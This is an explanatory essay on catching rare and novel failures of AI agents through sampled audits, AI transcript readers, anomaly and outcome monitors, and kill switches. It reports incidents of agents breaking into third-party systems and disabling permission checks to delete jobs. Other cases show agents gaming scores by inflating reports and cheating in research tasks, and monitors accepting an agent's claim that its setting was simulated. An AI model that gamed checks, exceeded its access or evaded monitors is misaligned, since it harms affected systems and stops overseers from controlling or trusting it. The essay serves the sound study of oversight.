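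Suppose the agent also sends two mistaken payments of $1 million each. These do 100 times as much damage as all the small errors together, but the sample has a 98% chance of missing both, and reviewers would then estimate the loss from large payments at zero. If the sample did include one, scaling it up to all 100,000 runs would give an estimated loss of $100 million, which is 50 times too high. Each month's estimate would therefore be badly wrong, even though the estimates would be correct on average over many months.

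Harm can be just as concentrated in a few actions within a run. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If three actions in a long run are harmful, a reviewer who saves time by reading a random 5% of the actions has only a 14% chance of seeing any of the three.

The obvious remedy is to review every action that could do great harm on its own. If only 200 payments a month exceed $10,000, the company can check all of them with less effort than it spends on its 1,000-run sample. This works as long as the company knows in advance which actions are dangerous.

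### Weighting the sample by risk

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide runs into groups and sample each one separately. In risk-weighted sampling, they also sample the groups that seem more dangerous at a higher rate. In a simple version, reviewers check all large payments and 1% of everything else.

For example, a company might have 100,000 runs, including 5,000 in which agents can move money, and be able to review 2,000 runs in total. A uniform sample would cover 2% of all runs. A weighted sample might include 1,500 of the payment runs, or 30% of them, and 500 of the other 95,000, or about 0.5%.

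If there are five bad runs and all involve payments, weighting raises the chance of the audit sample including at least one from 10% to 83%. If all five are among the other runs, weighting lowers it from 10% to 2.6%. For familiar failures, the company knows from experience which case is more likely, so weighting is an easy choice.

The company has to guess where novel failures will occur, but the guess doesn't need to be very good. In this example, weighting does better overall if there is at least a 9% chance that the bad runs involve payments. Even a rough idea of where harm can occur may be enough, because a new kind of failure can lose money only where an agent has access to money. Weighting does real damage when the company is wrong about which runs can cause harm or has left some off its list.

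Anthropic has had this second kind of problem. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not treat the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models as a source of risk. The company later found that these platforms had run without its bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the log of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic then reviewed the chats it had kept.

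That review was a stratified sample. An AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately sought dangerous answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, which were the most worrying because nobody had planned them, and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Since staff read all 62, they could have missed such misuse there only by misjudging a transcript. By the rule of three, finding none in the sample of 30 is consistent with misuse in up to 10% of the 378, or about 38 transcripts.

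Anthropic also monitors some of its internal agents' activity more heavily than the rest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is of the company's second risk report, gives the rates. One monitor reads all the output that models produce with extended reasoning in the most common agent harnesses. Another, which also reads the prompts, covers 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. After filtering out false alarms, the system passes about 50 runs a week to human reviewers.

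The 0.2% rate applies to individual calls to the model, so longer runs are more likely to be sampled. If the monitor picks calls independently, it has an 86% chance of reading at least one call from a run of 1,000, compared with 2% for a run of ten. The prompt of a late call often contains much of the earlier conversation, so reading it can reveal problems from hours before. But a short run with one destructive action can easily go unnoticed.

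Audits never sample runs outside the monitoring system. The same summary describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log or monitor. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

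Reserving part of the budget for a uniform sample of all runs is a sensible precaution, but it does little to catch very rare failures. If the company in the payment example doubled its reviews of ordinary runs to 1,000, its chance of drawing at least one of five bad runs among them would rise from 2.6% to 5.2%. Because it would review fewer payment runs, its chance of drawing at least one of five bad payment runs would fall from 83% to 67%. Uniform sampling helps much more with a novel failure that is fairly common. With 200 bad runs among the ordinary ones, the same change would raise the chance of drawing at least one from 65% to 88%.

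### Reading every transcript with AI

An AI model can read far more transcripts than people can, so a company might have a model read every transcript instead of a sample. The sampling fraction f is then 1, and the chance of at least one finding becomes 1 − (1 − r)^k. This works well for frequent failures that show in the text. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of agents doing alignment research, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the agents' attempts still tended to appear in their reasoning. A random sample of about 120 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such attempt, but it would have missed the cases outside the sample.

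The first difficulty in finding rare failures is making sure the search covers every relevant transcript. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. This brought the total to seven runs.

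The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is strong evidence about break-ins over the internet but much weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because Claude did not read transcripts without signs of internet access.

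Screening so many runs also produces false alarms. Suppose a model reads the 141,006 runs, recognises all six bad ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would face about 1,400 false alarms along with the six real cases, and at 50 runs a week they would need more than half a year to review them all. A second filter would shorten the list but might remove real cases. Tired or busy reviewers can also dismiss real cases. Anthropic found that when its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers had in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives.

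The most serious problem is that an AI reader's mistakes are not independent. If they were, a reader that recognises half of all bad runs would have a 98% chance of catching at least one of six. But if it recognises some kinds of failure and not others, it may well miss all six, and having it read them again won't help.

In the September assessment, Anthropic tested its existing offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on three of the incidents. The monitor would have flagged the Opus 4.7 attack and the research model's break-in, but it would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. In the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The agent had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this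 as true. When the experimenters removed the agent's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

People can check an AI reader by reading a random sample of the runs it has cleared. This is worth doing, but a sample can miss rare failures. By the rule of three, if people read 1,000 cleared runs and find no bad ones, up to 0.3% of the cleared runs could still be bad, which would be more than 400 in an archive the size of Anthropic's. A second AI reader that sees only the agent's actions and their results can read the whole archive, and is less likely to accept the agent's own account of what it was doing.

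## Automated monitors and failures they were not built for

Unlike a later audit, a monitor that runs alongside an agent can raise an alarm while there is still time to act. If the harness sends the monitor everything the agent does, the catch rate depends mostly on whether the monitor recognises failures. Developers can build that ability in several ways.

### Three designs and a parallel in computer security

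A developer can train a detector on examples of known failures. For the travel-booking agent, these might be transcripts of double charges, which the detector learns to tell apart from normal bookings. It then flags runs that resemble those failures.

A detector can also learn from healthy runs alone and flag whatever departs from them. This requires no examples of failure, but it assumes that failures look unusual and that healthy runs don't.

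A fixed outcome check does not depend on how the agent went wrong. It might compare the number of charges with the number of bookings, or confirm that the agent made every call the task requires. Somebody has to define a correct outcome beforehand.

Companies also prompt general-purpose language models to act as monitors. The prompt typically describes some known failures, and the model has to use its own judgement for anything else.

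Computer security has decades of experience with a similar choice between signature detection, which compares network traffic with patterns from known attacks, and anomaly detection, which compares it with a record of normal traffic. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, a signature system, using an old set of rules. Snort detected 54% of the attacks that its rules theoretically covered and 17% of those that were new to them. After considering false alarms and how easily attackers could avoid the relevant signatures, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%. The old rules therefore still caught some new attacks, but at only 15% to 31% of the rate for known ones.

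### Training on known failures

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They compiled 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless answers to the same requests. The misbehaviour included safety violations (such as insecure code), sycophancy (giving a wrong answer because the prompt suggests it) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is judged).

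Among 22 models tested as monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Changing the prompt often lowered one error rate but raised the other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless samples. When the prompt also asked it to quote evidence, it missed 7% but wrongly flagged 58%.

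Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of misbehaviour. Training on safety violations in code lowered its miss rate for such violations from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before training. When trained on the full set of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of gaming, which the researchers describe as unseen in training.

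The false alarm rates suggest that the model was poor at recognising gaming even before training, rather than that training destroyed an ability it once had. Yang and colleagues report these rates in detail for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which showed the same pattern. Before training, Qwen3-8B flagged 57% of the gaming samples in code and 47% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. After training on insecure code, it flagged 10% and 1%. The gap barely changed, from 10 percentage points to 9, because the model had learned to flag only things that resemble insecure code.

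Training on sycophancy seemed to transfer much better because the resulting 4B monitor flagged most samples, harmful or not. It missed little of almost any kind of misbehaviour, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless samples, which makes its alarms unusable.

These models are small, and the researchers produced most of the gaming samples by adding misleading cues to existing test questions. A larger monitor trained on real agent runs might generalise better. Still, a developer who sees the miss rate fall to zero on one kind of failure learns very little about the miss rate on other kinds.

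### Adding up small deviations

Detectors trained on healthy runs are meant to avoid this problem. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built several and tested them on 2,823 agent runs. They take less than a millisecond per step, which matters because monitoring can otherwise cost about as much as running the agent, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*.

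Dubey's main monitor turns each step into numbers that describe the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action, including how long it took and whether it caused an error. A small model fitted on healthy runs predicts the numbers for the next step. The deviation is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, measured in units of its normal variation.

An alarm that looks at one step at a time would miss a run in which every step is only slightly off. Dubey therefore uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Factories use it mainly to detect gradual shifts in a process, according to Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. The running total after step t is

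S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the deviation at step t, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. In the example below, the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and a fault begins at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
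| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

No single deviation is larger than 1.7, so an alarm with a per-step threshold of 3 would not go off, but the running total passes 4 at step 9.

In the example, the alarm takes five steps to build up, but many failures end sooner. In a public collection of runs that Dubey did not build, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset. The monitor's threshold was meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, and at that setting it detected 4.8% of the failures. The monitor also misses faults whose deviations all stay below the allowance, because these never add up. If every step after the fault in the example had a deviation of 0.4, the total would stay at zero however long the run lasted.

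Dubey planted failures in agent runs to see which kinds the monitor detects. The results varied a lot between the nine collections of runs.

| Planted failure | Share detected, by collection |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors cascade | 17% to 100% |
| Agent's goal changes abruptly | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |
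| Tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |

The monitor is good at detecting failures that change the agent's behaviour but bad at detecting those where only the content is wrong. Adding measurements of the content raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall. The monitor still misses a wrong but plausible number, because nothing about the step looks unusual. Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested also missed slow goal drift, even though drift is among the most familiar agent failures and CUSUM is designed to detect gradual change.

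### What counts as normal

A monitor of this kind depends heavily on the healthy runs it learned from. Dubey fitted the monitor on agents running Qwen2.5 and applied it to agents running Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools. It raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.527, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Dubey recalibrated the monitor on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC was 0.885.

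Recalibrating the monitor takes only seconds of computing, but someone first has to collect new runs and confirm that they are healthy. A company that changes its agent's model every few months would have to do this each time. If the new model has a fault that nobody has noticed, the monitor may learn to treat that fault as normal.

Failures that nobody planted were harder to detect. Of 30 runs at a high randomness setting, 11 failed on their own. Seven agents stopped without finishing, three made up a count, and one mixed in material it hadn't retrieved. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts, and it generally rated failed runs as more normal than healthy ones. There were very few cases, and the monitor had learned from runs at a different setting. Even with a baseline for the higher setting, it raised false alarms in 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished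 last step caught all seven agents that stopped early.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) also warn, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, that a detector can seem to recognise failure when it mostly measures length, because failed runs are often longer than successful ones. In their customer-service runs, counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716. A detector that compared the agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) with those from successful runs reached 0.787. That improvement is real, but much smaller than the improvement over guessing. For failures without any tool error, the figure was 0.624.

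They also tested a detector that compares the text of a run with the text of successful ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, even though the agent had not changed. This shows that a monitor's baseline for normal runs can be narrow.

### Checking the outcome

Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found 616 in which the agent's last message claimed an action, such as a refund, that never took effect. These false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in the retail tasks, and only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

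Dubey's outcome checks automate this kind of verification. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received, and another checks whether the agent made every required call. The total check alone caught 60% of failures, and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the CUSUM monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of the healthy runs.

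Dubey wrote the checks after looking at those failures, so the comparison favours the checks. A fairer test used 120 later runs with new tasks and unchanged checks. Together, the two checks caught 93% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They also caught all 110 failures in agents running Llama 3.1. The monitor had to relearn what normal looks like for a new model, but the checks needed no adjustment because the correct total for an order is the same whichever model calculates it.

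This makes outcome checks promising for novel failures. An agent might misread a price, skip a tool call, or declare the business closed, and in each case a simple check can detect the wrong outcome. But a check covers only the outcomes that someone thought to specify. If a tool returns the wrong price, the total will match the tool results and still be wrong. An agent that books the right flight and also sends the customer's passport details to a stranger would pass a check on the booking.

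A reliable alarm also makes rollback more useful. Dubey took 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged, returned each to its last fact-gathering step, and let the agent continue. With no further help, the agent succeeded in 16% of them. When it was told which check had failed, it succeeded in 45%. When it was given the values behind the finding, which often included the correct total, it did no better, succeeding in 36%. Across all 120 runs, repair raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and did not cause any correct run to fail.

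Retrying worked less well for failures outside the agent. When a tool was broken, the second attempt got the same bad result, and the best response was to end the run quickly.

### Hacking or honest failure

An outcome check can show that something went wrong without showing why. The cause matters if a company wants to respond differently to an agent that made a mistake and one that gamed its score. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors can tell the two apart.

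Agents had to reconcile orders with delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders in the agent's report that it had marked complete. An agent could raise its score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the report or marking orders complete without evidence. But an agent that recorded some wrong quantities by honest mistake could also get a perfect score, so the score alone could not distinguish dishonesty from honest error.

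Kezendirane labeled the runs by replaying each one, undoing the suspected manipulation in its final state, and checking whether the score fell. Of the 60 runs, 14 contained attempted manipulation and 35 were honest failures. The table shows how many of each the monitors flagged.

| Monitor | Attempts flagged, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt naming the two known tricks | 13 | 20 |
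| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules for the known tricks | 14 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, the small model raised too many false alarms or missed too much. Gemini did clearly better on the same inputs, and was also much better at the task itself. The fixed rules did best, as expected when the designers know exactly which tricks to look for.

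Kezendirane then tested a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added orders from outside the task to its report and completed them, which raised the completed share. Neither the rules nor Gemini flagged any of the 25 runs that used this trick, although 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations, across different prompts and inputs, mentioned the extra orders. Gemini did not classify the trick as manipulation even when the prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. With that prompt and the full log, it flagged seven of 25 honest failures, a higher rate than for the new trick.

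The small model flagged all 25 runs with the new trick and none of the honest ones. But its explanations all said that the agent had removed orders, when it had actually added some. When the researcher gave the model more detailed evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures. An alarm can be useful even if its explanation is false, but a reviewer who checks the explanation may well dismiss the alarm.

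One script produced all 25 runs, so they test only one new trick, and the main comparison includes only 14 attempts. The results do suggest that a monitor can either overlook an unfamiliar action entirely or describe it correctly without treating it as a problem.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Rare failures create a difficulty even for a monitor that recognises all of them. The share of alarms that are real is

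p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the share of runs that are bad, d is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and a is its false alarm rate.

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad. A monitor that flagged all six and 5% of the rest would raise about 7,050 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. If 10% of the runs were bad, 69% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. So a monitor can work very well for the common failures its designers tested and be close to useless for rare ones, even if its error rates are the same for both.

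Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff would stop paying attention to the alarms.

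The next table applies the formula to the 141,006 runs, assuming that the monitor flags all six bad ones.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,050 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 1 or 2 | 81% |

It is hard to show that a monitor is this precise. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 healthy runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. Dubey's two outcome checks raised no false alarms in 127 healthy runs across the two tests, which is consistent with a rate of up to 2.4%. Benchmarks don't help much either, since half the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench are misbehaviour.

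Long runs make false alarms more likely if the monitor judges each step separately. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step and independent errors, a 1,000-step run with no failures has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

A second filter that wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy runs would reduce 7,050 false alarms to about 70, provided the two checks' errors are independent.

Naagarajan and Streif suggest using monitors to rank runs for review instead of treating each alarm as a verdict. Reviewers can then start with the most suspicious runs and stop when their time is up. Ranking doesn't remove the underlying problem, because at an AUROC of 0.787, an average bad run would still rank below 21% of the healthy ones, or about 30,000 of Anthropic's runs. The highest-ranked of the six bad runs might come much earlier, though.

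### Whether more capable monitors transfer better

The obvious reply to the evidence on narrow detectors is to use a better general-purpose model as the monitor. Such a model has been trained on text about fraud, software bugs and many kinds of cheating, so it doesn't need separate training to detect each one. It can also infer a task's purpose and assess whether an action served it. On this view, monitors will get better at recognising novel failures as models improve, and small trained detectors are a temporary solution.

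Some evidence suggests that more capable models make better monitors. Gemini separated manipulation from honest failure better than the smaller model did, and Yang and colleagues found that most open models missed far more misbehaviour than proprietary models such as GPT-5 Mini. But capability doesn't seem to be enough. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, using several prompts and, in some tests, the full task specification. None reached an AUROC above 0.65. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success, regardless of what had happened.

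A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani had labelled these failures partly from the agents' closing messages, which may have helped a classifier that counts words. On a second benchmark, where the labels did not depend on the agent's language, the classifier reached 0.95 and the best language model 0.54. These results show that the runs contained a usable signal that the general-purpose models missed. They are not evidence that the classifier can detect other kinds of failure, because it had trained on this kind.

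*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tested this more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown an action from a coding test in which an agent looked up the correct solution in the project's version history. Claude did not find it suspicious, calling it "a routine investigation step". After reading a report about the loophole, it recognised the problem. The model evidently knew enough to understand the failure, but someone had to point it out first. This is one example, and looking at a project's history usually is routine.

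None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Several of Advani's judges were already old when the paper appeared, and Kezendirane ran Gemini with minimal reasoning. A current model allowed more reasoning might well connect the extra orders to the inflated score. Stronger models could therefore plausibly do better at catching failures that the monitor's prompt does not describe, but a company that relies on this should test its monitor on such failures.

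Letting a monitor compare several runs may help more than choosing a stronger model. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained one or more of 54 kinds of reward hacking. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it saw several side by side. Models had particular trouble with hacks that they could recognise only from the meaning of the code.

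Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, flags actions only by comparing groups of runs, so it needs no list of failures. It summarises every action, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights those that appear much more often in one group than in others. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions are a problem. The researchers used it to find a flaw they had not known about in the coding benchmark Commit0, where agents could recover the original code from the project's history. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 18.8%.

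In three tests, a reviewer who followed the tool's ranking reached a confirmed case within about four actions on average, compared with between six and 91 for random sampling. Descriptions of the behaviours the tool found also made weaker language-model monitors somewhat better at detecting them.

Comparison misses a loophole if every model exploits it equally often, because no group stands out. The method also works best when a behaviour occurs often enough to form a visible cluster. In one test, the suspicious actions made up 2% of one model's total (79 of 4,006). A failure that affects one run in 23,500 would leave only a few scattered points on the map, and a reviewer could easily overlook them.

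## Kill switches and the decision to stop

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something then stops the agent. Stopping it may be as simple as ending a process, which works equally well for a known bug and a failure nobody has seen before. Deciding when to stop it is harder, because someone has to judge how serious a failure is while it is still happening.

### Trigger, decision, halt and clean-up

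Using a kill switch takes four steps. First, a trigger, such as a monitor's alarm or a customer's complaint, alerts someone to the failure. Second, a person or an automatic rule decides whether to stop the agent. Third, the switch halts the agent. Fourth, clean-up deals with whatever would keep causing harm, such as a stolen password that still works.

If a failure causes harm at a steady rate, the total damage is approximately

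D = h × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + R

Here h is the harm per unit of time, t₁ is the time from the first harm to the trigger, t₂ is the time it takes to decide, and t₃ is the time from the decision until the activity ends. R is the harm that continues after the halt.

Suppose an AI customer-service agent starts granting refunds that are too generous, which costs $50 an hour. A reviewer notices after 20 hours, a manager takes three hours to decide to stop it, and switching it off takes one more. Customers later redeem $200 in vouchers that the agent should not have issued. The damage is $50 × (20 + 3 + 1) + $200 = $1,400.

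Suppose a purchasing agent gets into a loop and loses $20,000 a minute. An alarm goes off after one minute, staff take 30 minutes to decide to stop the agent, and the halt takes four. Returning goods that suppliers have already shipped costs another $100,000. The damage is $20,000 × (1 + 30 + 4) + $100,000 = $800,000.

An automatic decision to stop would save $150, or 11% of the damage, in the slow refund case and $600,000, or 75%, in the fast purchasing case. The company can reasonably leave the refund case to a manager, who has time to check whether the refunds were mistakes, but nobody has time to investigate the purchasing agent before stopping it.

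Assuming a steady rate of harm can be too optimistic, because an intruder who gets into one system can use it to reach others. If harm starts at $1,000 a minute and that rate doubles every ten minutes, the first ten minutes cost about $14,000 and the first 40 cost about $216,000, compared with $40,000 at a steady rate.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping an agent also costs something, such as lost work or a missed deadline. Let C be the cost of a stop, H the further harm it would prevent if the alarm is real, and p the probability that the alarm is real. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

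p > C / H

If pausing a test costs $5,000 and a real failure would do another $1 million of damage, stopping makes sense whenever the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. A responder who waits until a failure seems more likely than not will usually wait far too long.

The same formula explains why few companies stop at every alarm. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 1,200 was real. Stopping at each one would be worthwhile only if a real failure did more than 1,200 times as much damage as a stop. Checkpoints lower C, since a run paused by mistake can often resume where it left off.

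A company can write such a rule in advance for familiar failures, but for novel ones the staff on duty have to estimate p and H during the incident, perhaps from a symptom that looks harmless.

### Knight Capital

A company may lack a procedure for stopping an automated system even when the hazard is well known. By 2012, runaway trading programs were a known danger in the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have controls against erroneous automated orders. Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, had several such controls but no procedure for halting its main order router if the router malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the result.

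In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new orders happened to activate. The function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. On the morning of 1 August, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell short, and it lost over $460 million on them.

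The first warning came before any harm. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The second warning came at the open, when senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. They therefore noticed the problem quickly, and most of the 45 minutes went into looking for its cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

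Dividing the loss by the time gives about $10 million a minute. This is only a rough value for h, because Knight still held the positions after the router stopped, and the final loss depended on the prices at which it could close them. So some of the $460 million belongs in R.

An automatic stop could have worked before anyone diagnosed the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so they would have passed the limit in about a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

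Knight already had an automatic stop of this kind, which shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit. It had a chance to extend the idea in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the 2010 rule.

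### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. In the US, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally pauses the whole market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% pauses it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. In March 2020 the breakers paused trading on four days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, although nobody had designed them with a pandemic in mind.

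With a circuit breaker, the decision follows automatically from the trigger, so t₂ is close to zero. But because the breaker acts automatically, it also stops trading when a fall is justified. A 15-minute pause is short enough for that to be acceptable, but a badly chosen threshold can do harm. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently in part because traders hurried to sell before it halted trading, and regulators then suspended it.

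A breaker also has to measure something that the failure changes. A breaker based on a market index would probably not have stopped Knight, because Knight was buying about as much as it was selling and its effects on the index would have partly cancelled out. Single-stock breakers existed in 2012, but they did not end the episode either. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of their trading. Most of the other 117 stocks probably moved less than that. The size of Knight's own positions would have been a much better trigger than prices.

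### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was badly wrong. OpenAI's staff had weeks of warnings before the breach the company disclosed in July 2026, but didn't recognise how serious the problem was. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

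The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that no stop was needed |
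| 4–5 July | An internal software service failed after heavy use by agents | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began to rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
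| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | Finished blocking new runs of the test |
| 29 July | Staff found one more copy of a model from the same family still running | Shut it down |

The account of the early alarms comes from OpenAI itself. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July.

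Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests about eight and a half days later. In the delay formula, the wait for an alert accounts for 97% of that time. Even in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

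OpenAI's stop also came too late to limit the damage to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's staff and agents had already detected and stopped the activity on their systems. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited. In a hospital or a power grid, h could have been far higher, and an eight-day delay could have done much more harm.

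### Why the alarms did not lead to a stop

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation. Ordinary tools that companies use against human intruders and broken software still raised the alarms, because the agents' activity affected the network, the service and the accounts much as an intruder's would have. This is fairly good evidence that a trigger designed for familiar failures can also catch a new one.

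The decision to stop carried over much less well to unpredictable failures. On 27 June the responders correctly identified the source within the company, a group of agents in a hacking test, but still advised against a stop. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning in detail. One plausible reason is that the agents were supposed to hack, so a sign of hacking was easy to dismiss as part of the test.

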